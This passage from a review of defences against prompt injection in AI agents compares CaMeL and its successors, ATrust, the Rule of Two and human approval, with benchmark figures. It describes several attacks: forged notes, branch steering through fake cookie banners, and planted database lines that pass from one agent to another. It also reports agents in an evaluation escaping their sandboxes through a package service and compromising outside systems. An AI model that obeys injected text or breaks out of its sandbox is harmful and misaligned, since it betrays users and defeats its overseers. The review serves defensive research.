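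Finally, Carl edits the notes to change the price Bob agreed to pay for a brochure from €9,000 to €6,000. The interpreter finds the file, extracts Bob's real address, confirms that he may read the notes and sends them. Every check succeeds, and Bob receives a false record of the agreement. The label correctly identifies the notes file as the source of the figure, but it doesn't reveal that Carl altered the figure.

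A stricter policy can require trusted sources for important inputs. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Under this rule, Ana would have to approve nearly every invoice payment, or keep a list of account numbers she had already checked.

Policies also have to check what a message contains. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that uploads status reports to an approved service. Its guard checked only the destination, so when an injected instruction added a secret to the report, the guard allowed the upload. In a follow-up, a rule that accepted only the exact approved text stopped both attacks but also rejected both harmless reports because of their formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences handled all four correctly. Someone had to find the formatting problem and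 rewrite the rule for just one kind of upload, and a company may have hundreds of tools.

### Tasks completed and lost

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacked versions. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with and without CaMeL. Singh and Srinivasa report the original team's result. The last row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence.

| Test | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
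|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 84% | 77% |
| Zhang and Lu, Kimi-K2.5 | 90% | 43% |
| Zhang and Lu, Qwen3-Coder | 73% | 52% |
| Zhang and Lu, GPT-4o | 71% | 34% |
| *SecureClaw* | – | 30% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in these independent tests. None of the 629 attacks succeeded in the *SecureClaw* run, and no more than 0.54% succeeded with any of Zhang and Lu's five models. But in the same tests, CaMeL reduced task completion by far more than the seven percentage points originally reported.

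The setup may explain part of the difference. A planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack. Peters-Gill and colleagues added it and say the original team had to do so too. A test without it would make CaMeL look worse than it is. The policies also matter, since Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them off to avoid arbitrary choices about what to forbid, and with that setting Carl's rival would have received the notes.

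CaMeL reduces task completion less when the planning model is stronger. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those models also need CaMeL least against standard attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so a company looking only at that benchmark would see fewer completed tasks and no added security. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

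CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than filters and attributed this to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, which could reduce the computing needed and would keep private mail away from the company that hosts the planner. But Wang and Mannby found that weaker models accept more forged records, so a smaller quarantined model could let more false values into the program.

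### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL works best when the planner can map out the whole task in advance. Many tasks involve outside instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as the steps for booking on an unfamiliar website. AgentDyn, the harder benchmark in Zhang and Lu's study, has 60 ordinary tasks of this type in shopping, daily life and software projects. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the five models. The attacks all failed too, but this is weak evidence of security when the system didn't complete any of the ordinary tasks either.

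*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it can anticipate, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

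An attacker can exploit these branches. For example, the program may include a reasonable rule to dismiss any cookie banner that appears. An attacker can place a fake banner inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reports a banner, the interpreter takes the branch the planner wrote for that case, and the click opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies offer little protection because the effect of a click can't be determined from its coordinates without interpreting the image at that point.

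### When one CaMeL agent calls another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several CaMeL agents can form an insecure system. They built an orchestrator with two sub-agents, one that searched a database and one that sent messages, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker had planted a line in the database with an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the line as untrusted data. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary, including the planted line, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to email the applicants' details to the attacker.

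The label disappeared when one agent's data became another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this can happen in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, if the agents are flexible enough to combine tools in the usual ways.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they pass between agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. The additional drop in task completion was modest, at 3.2 percentage points on the industrial benchmark.

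This protects a company that runs all its own agents. But if Ana's assistant sends a question to the research firm, nothing forces that firm's agent to keep the variables away from its planner or to return accurate labels. Her assistant can still protect her own tools by treating the reply as untrusted.

Other successors strengthen the guarantee for a single agent. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to track information revealed by which lines of a program run. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. If the program then sends an email only when the flag is still set, the email reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't write the planner's program, so this is more a hole in the guarantee than a practical attack.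 Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language whose labels also cover such cases, and gave a computer-checked proof of its security. An agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off.

*CaMeLoT* checks the whole program before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires its incident team to approve disconnecting any computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step, possibly after a long investigation. *CaMeLoT* checks the program's possible paths beforehand and returns any that lacks the required approval to the planner for correction.

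### The Rule of Two and adaptive trust

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, restricts agents without needing an interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers actions such as payments, which can do damage without leaking anything.

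Ana's assistant has all three properties when it pays an invoice from her inbox. To comply with the rule, she could have one session read the invoices and prepare a list, and another make the payments without access to her mail. But the list contains text from the invoices, so the second session still processes untrusted input. Memory causes the same problem, since the sleeper attacks by Li and colleagues carried a stranger's text from one session to the next. The rule is a good quick check of a design if the designer also counts the agent's indirect input.

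Zhang and Lu wanted a defence that lets an agent learn from what it reads. Their system, ATrust, begins by trusting only the user's request. After each tool call, a small trained model splits the result into separate pieces of information and tags each piece as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust condenses the related pieces and adds them to what it trusts:

E(t) = E(t−1) + new related pieces

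where E(0) is the user's request. The model judges each new result against everything in E so far. If an agent is booking a table, for example, it can accept a verification code because it has already accepted the page that asked for one. The table compares ATrust with CaMeL on GPT-4o.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
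|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ATrust | 79.1% | 1.2% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

ATrust made the agent better at its ordinary work, probably because it removed distractions, and used only 9–16% more tokens than no defence. But it gives up the guarantee, because a trained model makes the security decision and an attacker can try to manipulate that model. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1% when the attacker put one sentence before the injection claiming that all the following sources were trusted and useful, and to 8.3% when an automated search looked for better wording. Determined attackers would probably achieve a higher rate than the one handwritten sentence did.

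Relevance is also a poor test for false information. A forged account number on an invoice is relevant to a payment task, so ATrust is likely to accept it.

### Asking a person

All these designs can pass difficult cases to the user. In his early writing on prompt injection, Willison called human approval of risky actions the best defence then available. The request should reach the user through a channel the model can't influence, as Unit 42 advised for peer agents. If the assistant writes "Shall I pay the printer as usual?", an injection can shape that sentence. Ana's bank can instead use its own app to show her the amount and account number from the actual payment order. Even this can fail if an attack is split into several steps that each look harmless, a weakness Truong-Le and colleagues found in the literature.

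People also get tired of approving requests. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a working day and one request in 5,000 is hostile. On average, the user will see a hostile request about once every 250 working days, and by then may be approving requests without reading them. Expertise offers limited protection. Willison recalls that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

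Asking the user for approval less often should help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three levels of approval. An agent could read public data after a basic check, but it would need a simple confirmation to change the user's own files based on untrusted data, and approval by more than one method for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The paper does not test the scheme on CaMeL. Every payment Ana makes would fall into the strictest level, which seems right for a few invoices a week but would be tiresome for a company that pays hundreds.

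The next table compares how the four approaches handle a false fact and an instruction to send out data. The entries are based on how each approach works.

| Approach | Injected order to send out data | False account number on an invoice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policies | Cannot add a step; a policy can stop a wrong recipient | Passes, unless a policy requires a trusted source | Tasks that the planner can't foresee |
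| Rule of Two | Fails if the agent has no private data or no way out | Fails if the agent can't pay | Fewer abilities in each session |
| ATrust | Usually removed as unrelated | Passes as relevant | A small share of attacks still succeed |
| Human approval | Fails if the user reads the request | Passes, unless the user checks the number elsewhere | Time and attention |

### Agent security as a systems problem

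*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from May 2026, makes the general case for limits outside the model. An operating system assumes that a program may be hostile and controls which files and connections it can reach. The paper recommends treating an agent's model the same way. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always defeat defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This conjecture is based on a long record of broken defences, first in image recognition and then in language models.

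They also analyse eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it shouldn't have. Six involved more permission than the task needed, and two exploited human mistakes. The researchers chose the cases themselves, and most concern data theft, where controls on information flow help most. The list therefore shows that the principles fit known attacks, but not what share of future attacks the principles would stop.

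The paper acknowledges that much is still missing. No reliable method exists for turning a request such as "don't share anything sensitive" into rules that a program can enforce. If a model writes the rules, its mistakes become part of the trusted computing base. Labels also accumulate. When a model reads five documents, software has to assume that the answer depends on all five, so the answer inherits all their labels. After enough steps, nearly every value carries every label, and a strict policy blocks nearly everything. Designers can permit exceptions, for instance by accepting instructions from signed documentation, but an attacker can try to exploit each one.

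A capable enough model might also break out of its restrictions. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes found that they could all reach a service for downloading software packages, and used it to communicate with one another and get onto the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to an incomplete boundary. The sandbox blocked direct connections, but the package service was a confused deputy because it made outside requests on the agents' behalf.

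This explanation is convincing, but gaps are easier to find afterwards than beforehand. As agents get better at finding them, developers need a trusted computing base small enough to check thoroughly. A large general-purpose package service was a poor thing to depend on. The incident is also a reason to train models not to look for ways out, since such models would test the boundary less.

### What the safeguard counts show

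In their review, Truong-Le and colleagues also extracted 452 safeguards from their 98 sources, published up to July 2026. They recorded 660 cases in which a source connects a particular safeguard with a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed 278 of these pairings, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

The safeguards are also unevenly distributed by purpose.

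| Purpose | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detect it | 141 | 31.2% |
| Contain the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correct the compromised state | 14 | 3.1% |
| Support recovery | 2 | 0.4% |

These counts don't measure how well deployed agents are protected. The 382 pairings without a direct assessment may include excellent defences that nobody has tested against the paired attack. A strong rating holds only under the conditions of the original study, which often exclude attackers who adapt. Some weak ratings come from papers that introduce a new attack and test it against a few simple defences, as *AgentPoison* did with a perplexity filter and reworded questions. The counts also give every defence equal weight, though one effective restriction on payments might protect more people than 50 filters.

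The totals also depend on judgement. Before settling their differences, the two people who coded the sources had recorded 412 and 218 safeguards, with only 172 in common. For those 172, they agreed 69% of the time on the safeguard's purpose and 41% on which part of the system it protects. Another pair of coders could have arrived at a total quite different from 452.

The shortage of work on recovery is too large to be explained only by how papers were coded, but the search may account for part of it. Companies were revoking passwords, restoring backups and notifying customers long before agents existed, and papers on those subjects would not mention agents. Agents still add problems that the older methods don't solve, such as finding every note that a model derived from a poisoned one. Even the familiar steps can go wrong, as when someone at Cline deleted the wrong publishing token.
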